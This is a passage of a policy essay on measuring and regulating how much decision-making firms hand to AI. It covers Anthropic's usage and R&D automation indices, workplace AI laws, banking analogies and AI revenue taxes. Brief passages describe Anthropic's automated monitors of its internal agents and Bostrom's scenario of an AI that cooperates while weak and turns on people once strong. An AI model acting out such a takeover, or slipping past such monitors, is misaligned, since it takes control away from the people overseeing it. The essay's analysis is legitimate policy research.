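The Anthropic Economic Index is based on what people do with Claude. Anthropic sorts conversations into five types of interaction and groups these into automation, where Claude completes a task with little input from the user, and augmentation, where Claude and the user work on it together. An instruction such as "translate this document" counts as automation.

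Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that 43% of use in the index's first edition was automation and 57% was augmentation. By September 2025, Anthropic put automation at about 50% on its chat service, Claude.ai, and at 77% among businesses that connect their own software to Claude through an application programming interface (API). For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) analysed conversations from February and found slightly more augmentation than before on both Claude.ai and the API. So the published shares do not show a steady rise in automation.

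The automation rates for chat and API use could each stay flat while total automation rose. Suppose chat stays 50% automated and API use 77%, while the API's share of all use grows, hypothetically, from 20% to 60%. Overall automation then rises from about 55% to 66%. Anthropic acknowledges that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use Claude, because a growing share of sessions are long tasks that Claude carries out as an agent.

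The latest edition, from June 2026, comes closer to measuring delegation. Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided on its own, from 1 for "none" to 5 for "extreme". Translations were among the outputs with the least autonomy, although a request for one is a standard example of automation. Claude had more autonomy when building websites, which involves many more choices. These ratings show why a measure of automation cannot serve as a measure of delegation.

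The same report compared Claude Code, a tool in which Claude works as an agent, with chat and Cowork, another Anthropic product. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and 0.37 points more on average. About two thirds of that difference arose because people delegated more of the same tasks. For a blog post, the typical chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session had one human prompt. Claude Code users choose the most capable models more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remained even among sessions with the mid-sized model Sonnet. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. People who want to delegate may pick Claude Code, which would explain part of the gap, but in either case a test of Sonnet alone could not have revealed the difference.

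The index has large gaps because it covers only one company's products and records little of what happens after a session ends. If Claude recommends a supplier, the transcript may not show whether a manager looked at any others. Anthropic expects AI systems to deal with each other more often, perhaps in ways that neither people nor simple classifiers can follow.

### The R&D Automation Index covers one company

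Anthropic also measures delegation inside its own laboratory. In September 2026, it published a prototype, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the levels run from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

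Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work had reached at least level AL3 by then, and none had reached AL5. This series comes closer to a delegation rate than any other regular series, because its levels describe who directs the work.

Anthropic's own models produced the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. Much of an engineer's judgement never appears in a message, so such records could easily make the AI's part look larger than it was. A new rating model might also rate the same work differently. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let independent evaluators with access to internal data monitor these metrics, but outsiders may still struggle to check the result. After METR reviewed how fast Anthropic's research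 was accelerating, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to verify (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

Anthropic also reported how it supervises the roughly 30,000 agents running on its main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August. Another system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person. Both systems look for dangerous behaviour, so these figures don't measure how often an employee checks whether an agent made a sensible choice.

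One clue comes from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which reports that by August, agents working interactively with employees logged six times as many hours as the employees did. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so supervision at Anthropic can hardly mean reading it all. But the six-to-one ratio exaggerates how much people have handed over, because agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, such as a decision or an approval, according to Business Today's coverage of the same study in *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*

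Anthropic does not have access to other companies' internal records, so its economists interviewed people at 58 of its US business customers. According to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*, the most valuable uses of AI almost always required changes to processes, roles or reporting lines, which is probably where a shift in who decides would occur. Only two companies said AI had eliminated a role and cost someone a job, though about two thirds said they hired fewer people than they otherwise would have. The sample is not representative, but it suggests that a government waiting for layoffs could miss a good deal of delegation.

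### Measuring how well a society could cope

The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, the proposal by Gandhi and colleagues that lacked a baseline when they tried it on Australia, approaches the problem from the other side. It measures the society that AI enters, using methods from research on disasters and infrastructure. The researchers first define what makes a society resilient, then choose things they can measure as stand-ins. They sort these indicators into three groups:

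| Group | What it measures | Example for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Conditions that expose a society to harm | Reliance on digital services |
| Coping capacity | Means of responding right after a shock | Number of security professionals |
| Adaptive capacity | Policies that lower the risk over the longer term | Training of future security staff |

The data can come from questionnaires, expert judgement or published statistics. For instance, Gandhi and colleagues suggest estimating how many security professionals a country has from its users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They regard the framework as preliminary and want it to cover more kinds of risk.

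A measure based on vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity would need some changes to cover delegation, because coping capacity refers to the immediate aftermath of a shock and delegation may never produce one. But the underlying idea still applies well. For bank lending, vulnerability could be the share of loans that AI decides, coping capacity the number of employees who can still assess an application, and adaptive capacity the training of new ones. A regulator could test this by having a bank process loans without AI for a day. The test would address whether people could still take decisions back, which is the most important question for permanent disempowerment.

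### An indicator does not supply a trigger level

A measure used for policy also needs a threshold that triggers action. Kulveit and colleagues say that researchers still have to identify the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised. Researchers have no past case to learn from. Rapid change adds to the difficulty. A regulator who received only Anthropic's February and August figures would have seen the share of AI-led research pass 10%, 20% and 25% between the two.

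A high level of delegation might not be bad. In the invented economy of 1,000 firms, every firm delegates, whether its choice costs the economy 30 or 5. A perfect measure of delegation would read 100% in both cases, although the firms end up worse off in the first and better off in the second. Kulveit and colleagues name this problem as another open question, asking how to tell AI that usefully extends what people can do from AI that displaces their influence.

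The people who delegate may not warn of problems either. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their sessions. Those who used Claude in the most automated way were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, their job security and the meaning of their work. Roughly 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which make up 4% of US employment. The most optimistic users may be right about their own careers, but their optimism isn't evidence about the economy as a whole.

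Economic growth can also mask a loss of influence, as Kulveit and colleagues warn. A working paper from the Anthropic Institute, which NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026) summarises, happens to illustrate this. Its authors modelled the US economy in 2030 under different assumptions about AI and stress that the scenarios are not forecasts. The last column below multiplies GDP by labour's share, assuming that the share would have stayed at 60% without AI:

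| Scenario for 2030 | GDP (without AI = 100) | Labour's share | Total income from labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Substantial effect | 108.3 | 56.1% | 60.8 |
| Extreme effect | 132.4 | 45.2% | 59.8 |

In the extreme scenario, the economy is almost a third larger, but workers as a group earn about what they would have earned anyway. The change would therefore appear as a boom in GDP but barely show up in total wages. Labour's share of income does reflect the change, but it would be the same whether the extra income went to a few shareholders or to every household through a public fund, even though these outcomes would leave people with very different amounts of influence.

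### Other policies also rely on imperfect indicators

Governments routinely act on imperfect indicators, so requiring a known tipping point may be too strict. Many central banks aim for 2% inflation, although economists don't think the economy breaks down at 3%. Central banks also rely on estimates of things nobody can observe directly, such as how much an economy could produce without overheating. Regulators limit fine particles in the air even though researchers have found no level at which the particles are harmless. Both thresholds are partly conventions, and they work because enough people accept them.

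This addresses the missing tipping point well, since a legislature could also pick a figure for delegation and revise it later, but it addresses less well the problem that good and bad delegation look alike. More soot is worse than less, and inflation far above the target is unwelcome whatever the exact target, so a regulator knows which way to push. Whether more delegation is better or worse depends on facts the indicator leaves out. Central banks can also learn from decades of past inflation and reverse a mistaken rise in interest rates, whereas a firm that has dismissed its experienced staff may need years to replace them. Climate policy is a closer parallel because carbon dioxide also accumulates and is slow to remove, but in that case physics connects the indicator to the harm.

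An indicator needs to be more accurate when it triggers a more expensive response. Suppose half of all alarms about delegation are false. If each alarm leads to a $1 million inquiry, the average waste is $500,000 per alarm. If each leads to an order to return decisions to people, at a cost of $1 billion, the average waste is $500 million. The existing data series are probably good enough to justify an inquiry into a sector where delegation seems to be rising fast. Investigators could then find out what the data do not show, such as who can overrule the AI systems and whether anyone at a firm still knows how to do the work.

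## Which policy tools act on delegation directly?

Governments could regulate the firm that delegates a decision, the AI agent that takes it on, or the economy around them, rather than the model itself. Some rules like this are already law. The table applies the five requirements for a policy handle to each family of tools, taking harmful delegation across the whole economy as the risk, although most of these tools were designed for narrower risks.

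| Tool | Unit | Indicator | Trigger | Who is bound | Does it lower total delegation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of decisions | One decision about a person | Whether someone reviewed it | Sole or heavy reliance on AI | The firm or public body | Only if review costs nearly as much as the work |
| Rules for organisations that use AI | A firm | Share of decisions without human approval | None agreed | The firm | Yes, if they set a limit and bind its competitors too |
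| Agent governance | An AI agent | Its recorded actions | Limits its owner chooses | The owner | Little, but it could supply data |
| Sector rules modelled on banking | A sector | The sector's total | None agreed | Every firm in the sector | Possibly, and they could keep delegation reversible |
| Taxes on AI revenue | Revenue | The part AI earned | Any such revenue | The firm | Yes, if high enough |
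| Limits on AI ownership | An asset | Its legal owner | Ownership by an AI system | Firms and registries | Little |
| Resilience programmes | A society | Its ability to cope | None agreed | Governments | No, they reduce the damage |

### Rules that protect people one decision at a time

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, limits decisions that a computer makes alone. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban on fully automated decisions, with exceptions such as contractual necessity or the person's explicit consent. A bank that lets AI reject loan applications with no employee involved must therefore qualify for one of the exceptions.

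Through its Digital Omnibus package, the European Commission wants to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. Member states seem less keen. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, found that an early draft by the Council of the EU appeared to have dropped the change to Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Neither Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) nor The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* lists Article 22 among the changes in that position, though both are short summaries. Talks with the European Parliament cannot begin until Parliament adopts its own position, so the ban still stands.

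The EU's AI Act adds duties, including human oversight and automatic logging of what the system does, for high-risk uses of AI such as employment screening, credit scoring and education. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them. According to a table by FEDIL, a Luxembourg industry federation, the new date is 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* notes that the Act applies to deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, as well as to the providers that build it. The Act can therefore bind a bank directly, though its rules on general-purpose models do not.

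California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, covers fewer decisions but is more specific about the review. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. Under the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate its output, for example by checking personnel files, samples of work or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, the employer may not use it. The employee must receive a written notice and may ask for a description of the data behind the decision. The law covers public bodies as well as companies.

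National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* points out that the statute does not define "primarily relies", so an employer could claim that a manager made the decision and only glanced at the software. The statute partly deals with this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used a system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

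The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes an hour of a manager's time and costs $60, an employer that considers only this penalty saves money by skipping the review whenever the chance of getting caught is below 12% (60 ÷ 500). Courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees, so the deterrent may be stronger.

SB 947 has all five elements of a policy handle for protecting employees. The unit is a dismissal or disciplinary decision, an official can check whether anyone reviewed it, and the employer has to act. But the law concerns how an employer uses software to judge its staff, so it does not apply if a company replaces 300 employees with AI and its managers choose whom to dismiss without consulting software.

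Review might still slow delegation by making it more expensive. For the fictional insurer, a claim handled by a person costs 24, of which 20 is for the person's work. If AI prepares the decision and a person checks it, the claim costs 5 (1 for the AI and 4 for the remaining errors) plus the cost of the check. The insurer therefore keeps the old process only if the check costs more than 19, so in this case a review requirement holds back delegation only if reviewing takes almost as long as deciding.

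Imagine a bank that handles 200,000 loan applications a year. If a loan officer spends 45 minutes on each, the bank needs about 94 officers, each working 1,600 hours a year. If AI prepares every decision and a person reviews it for two minutes, the bank needs only about four. It could have a person review every application, and pass an inspection that checks for a reviewer's name on each file, while still losing about 90 of the 94 people who know how to judge a loan.

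These laws also miss many of the decisions that matter for gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues mention hiring, investment and the choice of suppliers. Of these, only hiring is directly about a person who could complain, and SB 947 doesn't cover it. The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have covered hiring, promotions and job assignments, and would have applied to independent contractors as well as employees, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Even that bill would have allowed a factory to let AI choose its steel supplier.

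PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that another California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. This goes further than SB 947 because it reserves a kind of work for people, rather than only requiring them to confirm a result. But AB 1979 doesn't limit how many patients one professional may handle with AI's help.

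California has also created something closer to an economy-wide indicator. From January 2027, SB 951 will require employers to disclose in mass-layoff notices when AI or other automation is wholly or substantially the cause, which jobs are affected and which functions they are automating. The state will publish summaries. Employers may understate the role of AI, and the notices will miss firms that stop hiring instead of laying people off. Officials will still be able to add up the notices, which they cannot easily do with thousands of separate reviews.

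### Rules for whole organisations

A rule that limits total delegation would have to cover more than one decision at a time. For example, it could cap the share of loans that a bank may decide without human approval, or require a minimum number of people able to take over.

Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed in a 2025 report for the Carnegie Endowment that regulation of frontier AI should focus on the companies that develop it. Goemans and colleagues call this approach entity governance. It covers a company's reporting channels, safety committees and lines of responsibility, and stricter versions require the company to register or obtain a licence. The reasoning is that an organisation's incentives and culture shape how it handles risk, whichever model it is working on.

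Rules that bind only developers do not limit how much other firms delegate to AI. A well-run developer with an excellent safety committee can still sell reliable systems to firms that delegate too much. But Goemans and colleagues define entity governance to include organisations that deploy AI, so it can also cover banks, insurers and ministries, many of which already answer to a regulator that can inspect their records.

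In the invented economy of 1,000 firms, when every firm delegates everything, each ends up 20 worse off than if none had. Suppose gains and losses are proportional to the amount delegated, and a law limits every firm to delegating half as much. Each firm then gains 5 and loses 15, so it is only 10 worse off. No manager has to be unusually conscientious, because competitors face the same limit.

If the law forbids only 500 of the firms to delegate, those firms end up at −15 and the exempt ones at −5. Both groups do better than they would if all firms were free to delegate, but the bound firms trail their exempt rivals by 10 and will probably lobby against the law or lose customers. A law might at first cover only large firms in this way, because small ones are harder to inspect.

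Goemans and colleagues see three weaknesses in entity governance. It works poorly for open-weight models and when responsibility is spread across many organisations, licences can protect established companies from newcomers, and compliance can turn into paperwork. Spread responsibility is a serious problem for delegation, which by definition involves many firms. A regulator could reduce this problem by making each firm answer for its own delegated decisions, whoever supplied the software. The regulator would still have to choose the limit on delegation, and no one has shown that half is better than a third or nine tenths.

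### Rules for AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, such as finding a supplier, negotiating and paying. Agent governance deals with how much authority an agent has and how it interacts with other agents, so it is the only approach Goemans and colleagues discuss that is explicitly about delegation. They cite Chan and colleagues' *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) for some of the technical means, including a unique identifier for each agent, limits on what it may access, and shared protocols that let agents communicate.

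A factory might let its purchasing agent spend up to $10,000 and require a manager's approval above that. If the agent accepts a bad contract, the supplier can use an identifier attached to the agent to find out who owns it. A protocol could require two agents to confirm the price and delivery date in a standard form before either can commit its owner to a deal.

Identifiers could also help with measurement. If payment records showed which agent initiated each payment and whether a person approved it, a statistics office could total the spending that no person approved, one of the quantities Kulveit and colleagues want to track. This would first require banks and software companies to adopt a common standard and firms to disclose the data.

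Access limits are a weaker tool against delegation because the factory sets them to protect itself. As the factory comes to trust the agent, it has a strong reason to raise the limit from $10,000 to $100,000. If a law fixed the limit, the factory could split a $50,000 order into five orders of $10,000. Goemans and colleagues want agent governance to prevent failures when agents interact, but here too, greater reliability may encourage firms to delegate more.

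Cloud companies, which rent out the computers that many AI systems run on, could in theory monitor their customers too. Goemans and colleagues discuss looking for dangerous content and unusual spikes in computation, but point to serious obstacles in privacy law and cost. Even perfect monitoring of this kind would not flag an insurer that uses AI to process claims, because its content is harmless and its computing load routine.

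### What banking regulators added after 2008

Banking is the best-known case of regulators who supervised individual firms and later added rules for the system those firms form. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bank regulators concentrated on whether each bank was sound. In particular, they required each bank to hold enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses.

Banks that each follow such a rule can together make the system less stable. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 10, and must keep capital at 10% of assets. It loses 2, which leaves assets of 98 and capital of 8. To return to 10%, it has to sell 18 of its assets, leaving 80. If one bank does this, prices hardly move. If all banks sell at once, prices fall, every bank loses capital again, and they all have to sell more. A step that is sensible for one bank can be ruinous when all banks take it, and harmful delegation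 has the same structure.

Regulators knew about such connections before 2008. Hacker and colleagues trace the policy debate to a 1990 report, and a 1998 EU directive tried to limit the risk of problems spreading through payment systems. After the crisis, governments put much more weight on the system as a whole. The regulation that established the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system, defines systemic risk as a disruption of the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. Macroprudential rules, which address the whole system, let regulators require all banks to hold extra capital when lending grows unusually fast, and very large banks to hold it at any time.

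This approach combines a system-wide indicator with a duty on each firm, which none of the rules on AI decisions does. A comparable rule for lending might apply when AI decides more than 60% of a country's home loans. Each bank would then have to keep enough loan officers to process a fifth of its applications without AI. For the bank with 200,000 applications, that means 40,000 applications at 45 minutes each, or about 19 officers. The bank could still let AI prepare all its decisions in normal times. The officers would be a reserve, like a bank's capital, and would make it more realistic to take decisions back from AI later.

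Delegation also differs from banking in how it is supervised and measured. Banks already had supervisors with legal powers over them, whereas no agency oversees delegation in every industry. Banks also had balance sheets in a broadly common format, so regulators could add up loans and losses across the sector. There is no comparable standard for recording decisions. The logs that the AI Act will require might provide some of the data, but only for high-risk uses and not before December 2027.

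Hacker and colleagues cite Palumbo's related criticism that the EU's rules on systemic risk in AI and online platforms have a weaker democratic basis than macroprudential tools, which have fairly explicit mandates and sets of indicators. Other researchers they cite find that although the AI Act uses the word "systemic", its concepts of risk mostly apply below the level of the whole system.

Perhaps the largest difference is that economy-wide delegation could proceed without a crisis. In 2008 banks failed within weeks of each other, the public could see the damage, and legislators had a reason to act. The definition of systemic risk that guides the European Systemic Risk Board also depends on a disruption. But delegation could spread while every loan arrives on time and every invoice gets paid. If a government waited for a similar crisis before acting, there might be few loan officers left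 to call back.

Banking and insurance supervisors could start trying the idea without a new agency for the whole economy, by asking the firms they already inspect how many decisions AI makes and how many employees could take over those decisions. This would leave out most of the economy, but it would produce the first comparable figures.

### Taxes and limits on ownership

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that apply across sectors. One is a progressive tax on AI-generated revenue. Governments would use the money to redistribute income and subsidise human participation in important sectors.

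A tax can correct the incentive in the economy of 1,000 firms. A firm that delegates gains 10 and causes a loss of 30, of which it bears only 0.03. A tax of 29.97 makes it bear the full loss, so it will not delegate. A firm that would gain 40 still delegates, as it should, because its gain exceeds the loss. If delegation causes a loss of only 5, the right tax is 4.995 and every firm delegates. A well-chosen tax could therefore discourage harmful delegation and still allow useful delegation, without an official having to judge each case.

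But the government must know how large the harm is to set the right tax. If the true loss is 30 and the tax is 5, every firm still delegates. If the true loss is 5 and the tax is 30, no firm delegates, and the economy misses a net gain of 5,000. A tax on AI revenue is cruder than a tax on harm. A company that earns a lot from an AI translation service may displace very little human influence, while a small purchasing system may direct a large budget and earn no revenue of its own. Tax offices would also have to separate the income AI earned from the income people earned in the same firm.

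A subsidy to keep people in the work becomes more expensive as AI improves. For the insurer, a claim costs 24 with a person and 11 with AI, so the subsidy must exceed 13 per claim. If AI improves until it makes no more mistakes than a person, its cost per claim falls to 5 and the subsidy must exceed 19. For an insurer with 50,000 claims a year, the annual bill rises from 650,000 to 950,000.

Kulveit and colleagues also propose restricting AI ownership of assets or participation in markets. They worry that some AI systems might effectively own themselves. A ban on ownership is comparatively easy to write, because land and company registers already record owners. But it addresses a late stage of the process. A pension fund would comply even if it let AI decide how to trade and vote the shares it owns. So would a company whose human directors sign whatever its AI system recommends. Restricting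 market participation would reach further, but would also rule out much of the automated trading that firms already do.

### Evasion, foreign competition and dependence on the state

Kulveit and colleagues expect measures that limit AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, first because they think firms may delegate to AI even if the law forbids it. The more value a rule sacrifices, the more a firm gains by evading it. For the insurer, the gap between human and AI costs grows from 13 to 19 per claim as AI improves, so it gains more each year by calling a two-minute glance a human decision. A rule that works in its first year may therefore need stricter enforcement every year.

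International competition is a problem even if every domestic firm obeys the rules. If some countries forgo the economic benefits of AI to preserve human influence, the most powerful economies could be those where people have the least influence. How much this matters depends on which decisions are delegated to AI. The EU can make a foreign lender follow its rules when serving European customers, since it can deny the lender access to its market. It has much less control over how a foreign manufacturer chooses suppliers, and that manufacturer may undercut European ones in the rest of the world.

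The third difficulty is that people who depend on state transfers lose some of their influence over the state. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that no longer depends on its people with states that live on resource revenues and respond less to their citizens. They conclude that redistribution only shifts to the state the burden of keeping the economy aligned with human interests. A tax on AI revenue could create this dependence even if it corrects firms' incentives well.

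This is a serious objection to a tax that funds transfers, but less so to one that funds human work, because people whose work is really needed keep some bargaining power. A publicly funded employee whose only task is to approve AI decisions, however, has little more leverage than someone who receives a transfer.

Kulveit and colleagues want to strengthen human influence as well as limit AI. They suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, a requirement that people can understand AI systems or their outputs, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Apart from the requirement for understandable outputs, their suggestions are still a research agenda. That requirement comes closest to a usable rule, because an official could test whether a loan officer can explain a decision.

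### Programmes for societal resilience

Resilience programmes are meant to help a society withstand and recover from harm that other measures fail to prevent. Goemans and colleagues treat them as a complement to their other layers of governance. Britain's AI Security Institute has a programme that studies real uses of AI and their effects, including the financial instability that autonomous agents might cause. Such research could help a government notice where dependence on AI is growing.

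The usual idea of recovery does not quite suit delegation, because a country that copes well with a failure of its AI systems gets them running again quickly and delegates as much as before. Gandhi and colleagues describe a tension in resilience research between preserving an existing system and changing it. They mention "transformative capacity", the ability to change the system fundamentally, but include it under adaptive capacity in their own framework. It might deserve separate measurement for delegation, because a ministry may have an excellent backup supplier of AI but nobody left who could run its benefits office in another way.

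Resilience measures have a practical advantage over taxes and limits because they don't require agreement on how much delegation is too much. A bank that trains loan officers, or a ministry that practises working without AI, benefits whether or not gradual disempowerment is likely.

### Does slow diffusion leave enough time?

Some researchers doubt that AI calls for such unusual measures. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they also consider "normal" despite their transformative effects. According to a summary by Aalborg University, they expect AI's impacts to unfold over decades and think existing institutions are sufficient to keep people in control.

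They distinguish inventing a method from building products on it and from diffusion, the process by which people adopt those products and adapt to them. In his slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and products and says that model evaluation does not show whether products are useful, which fits the insurer's case. If diffusion is slow, legislators can watch early adopters, courts can settle what "primarily relies" means, and regulators can correct their mistakes.

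The two authors also recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk and reducing uncertainty as a policy goal. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply by oliviahelens that also appears on the forum LessWrong, they warn that drastic measures against superintelligent AI could make matters worse if AI turns out to be normal. Oliviahelens accepts that they are probably closer to right about the labour market of 2035, but objects that impacts may be gradual only at first, and that a gradual start doesn't show that AI resembles earlier technologies.

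Legislative timetables give some indication of how much time institutions need. The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply 40 months later. Suppose AI made 5% of some type of decision when the Act came into force. If that share grows by 3 percentage points a year, it will reach 15% by the time the duties apply. If it doubles every year, it will reach about 50%. The duties would be reasonably prompt at the slower growth rate but very late at the faster one.

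Recent data offer some support for each possibility. US Census Bureau surveys show that the share of firms using AI has risen only modestly since late 2025, while delegation inside Anthropic has grown very fast. The Census figures better reflect the wider economy, though they measure use rather than delegation. Management software seems to have spread well before laws to regulate it. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* cites a 2025 OECD survey in which 90% of American managers reported having at least one algorithmic management tool, while California's rule on dismissals does not take effect until 2027.

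Slow diffusion would give governments time to respond to evasion and to correct a badly set tax or limit. It would not change the incentive in the economy of 1,000 firms, where delegating is profitable for each firm whether the others take two years or forty to do the same. Legislators would still have to pass a rule that binds all the firms, at a time when delegation was profitable and little had visibly gone wrong.

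## Did the available tools shape which threats got attention?

Frontier AI policy focuses on weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. Capability tests and scaling policies suit these threats much better than they suit economy-wide delegation. This could be a coincidence, or the available tools could have helped determine which threats got attention. If they did, the lack of attention to delegation is poor evidence of how serious it is.

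The origin claim is that people came to worry about weapons and takeover because they had tools for dealing with them. It is easily confused with the exclusion claim, which is that the tools later kept other threats off the agenda, wherever the original worries came from. For example, a town that installs speed cameras was presumably already worried about speeding, so the cameras did not create the worry. But if the police then spend their days processing camera fines, they may catch fewer drunk drivers, whom the cameras cannot detect.

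The answer also depends on whether a lack of "attention" means that experts have never heard of a threat, or that they know it well but official lists leave it out and staff and money go to other threats.

### How policy studies explain such influence

Researchers who study organisations have long argued that solutions can come before problems. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) describes organisations, such as universities, with unclear goals, methods that their own members only partly understand, and participants who come and go. Problems, solutions and decision-makers arrive more or less separately, and decisions depend partly on which of them happen to meet. The mix includes "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer", as when a university buys a large computer and soon finds tasks for it.

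John Kingdon applied a version of this idea to US federal policy in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Specialists work on their favourite proposals for years and wait for a problem that will make politicians listen. Supporters of mass transit presented the same buses and trains first as a remedy for traffic congestion, then for air pollution, and later for the energy shortage. Kingdon also argued that a problem is much more likely to come up for a decision if someone can attach a workable proposal to it.

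Lascoumes and Le Galès (2007), in *Introduction: Understanding Public Policy through Its Instruments*, argued that every policy instrument contains a theory, often fairly explicit, of how those who govern relate to those they govern, so no instrument is neutral. A government that taxes sugary drinks assumes that obesity depends on what shoppers choose, while one that limits the sugar in each bottle holds manufacturers responsible. Once officials have built offices and statistics around either assumption, they find it hard to switch to the other. By the same reasoning, a regulator who relies on capability thresholds assumes that danger depends mainly on what a model can do and that its developer is the right party to control that danger.

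*Instrument constituencies and the supply side of policy innovation* (Voß and Simons, 2014) describes how economists, consultants, brokers and officials who had built careers on emissions trading worked together to develop it, defend it and spread it to new places. Researchers still have only limited evidence of how often such groups form around policy instruments and how much influence they have.

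These theories lead to different expectations about AI. If people with a solution go looking for problems, evaluators should have tried to extend their tests to delegation, and the list of threats should have grown. Lascoumes and Le Galès give more reason to expect delegation to be left off the list, because a harm without a dangerous model does not fit the view of the problem built into the instrument.

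### Which came first, the threats or the tools?

The order of events is a fairly simple test of the origin claim, since a tool cannot create a worry that people already had. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made AI takeover widely known. In one of its scenarios, an AI system cooperates while it is weak and turns on people when it is strong enough to win. In February 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, examined how attackers could use AI for hacking, drone attacks and propaganda. In March 2022, Urbina and colleagues reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that drug-discovery software generated 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in under six hours when they rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it.

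The tools came afterwards. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after ARC Evals had tested it for self-proliferation. Shevlane and colleagues published their proposal for dangerous-capability testing that May. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September, and President Biden set his compute threshold in October. In November, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body to test models. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024.

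The strong claim that the available tools determined which threats got attention is wrong. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that misuse and takeover scenarios had motivated the existing frameworks for testing AI. They are not historians and made the point in passing, but they were arguing that the field had neglected a threat, so they had no obvious reason to play down the tools' influence.

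The narrow focus is also older than the tools. In their 2018 report, Brundage and colleagues left out indirect threats, such as those from mass unemployment, and threats that arise when actors without bad intentions interact. They called these threats real and important but beyond the report's scope. A year later, Zwetsloot and Dafoe warned that the habit of dividing risks into misuse and accidents put AI policy in danger of addressing too few problems with too few solutions. No developer had a scaling policy at the time, so the habit may well have shaped the tools instead of the other way round.

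Researchers also described the gradual threats early. *Superintelligence* has a chapter on economies in which machine labour pushes human wages below subsistence, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe listed labour displacement and monopolistic markets among the structural effects of AI. In March 2019, Paul Christiano published *What failure looks like*, a widely read forum post. Part of it describes a society that gets better and better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, until people can no longer steer it towards what they care about. Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, where ARC Evals began. Researchers therefore discussed both sudden and gradual threats for years, sometimes in the same person's work, but only the sudden ones got a widely used set of tests.

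The tests probably changed how people describe the threat of biological weapons, though they did not create the fear of it. Evaluators ask how much one model helps one person with limited training, which puts less emphasis on an attacker who combines several models, or on a company that sells DNA without checking its customers. But the fear also shaped the tools. Officials were already worried about biological weapons, so Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the general threshold.

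### What twelve companies chose to cover

If tools exclude threats, their effect should be visible in the documents that developers write around them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its own. Counting the entries in METR's list gives the following picture:

| Threat | Policies that list it (out of 12) |
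|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattacks, including malware | 11 |
| Automated AI research | 6 |
| Loss of control, misalignment or autonomous operation | 5 |
| Manipulation or persuasion | 2 |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 |
| Economy-wide delegation | 0 |

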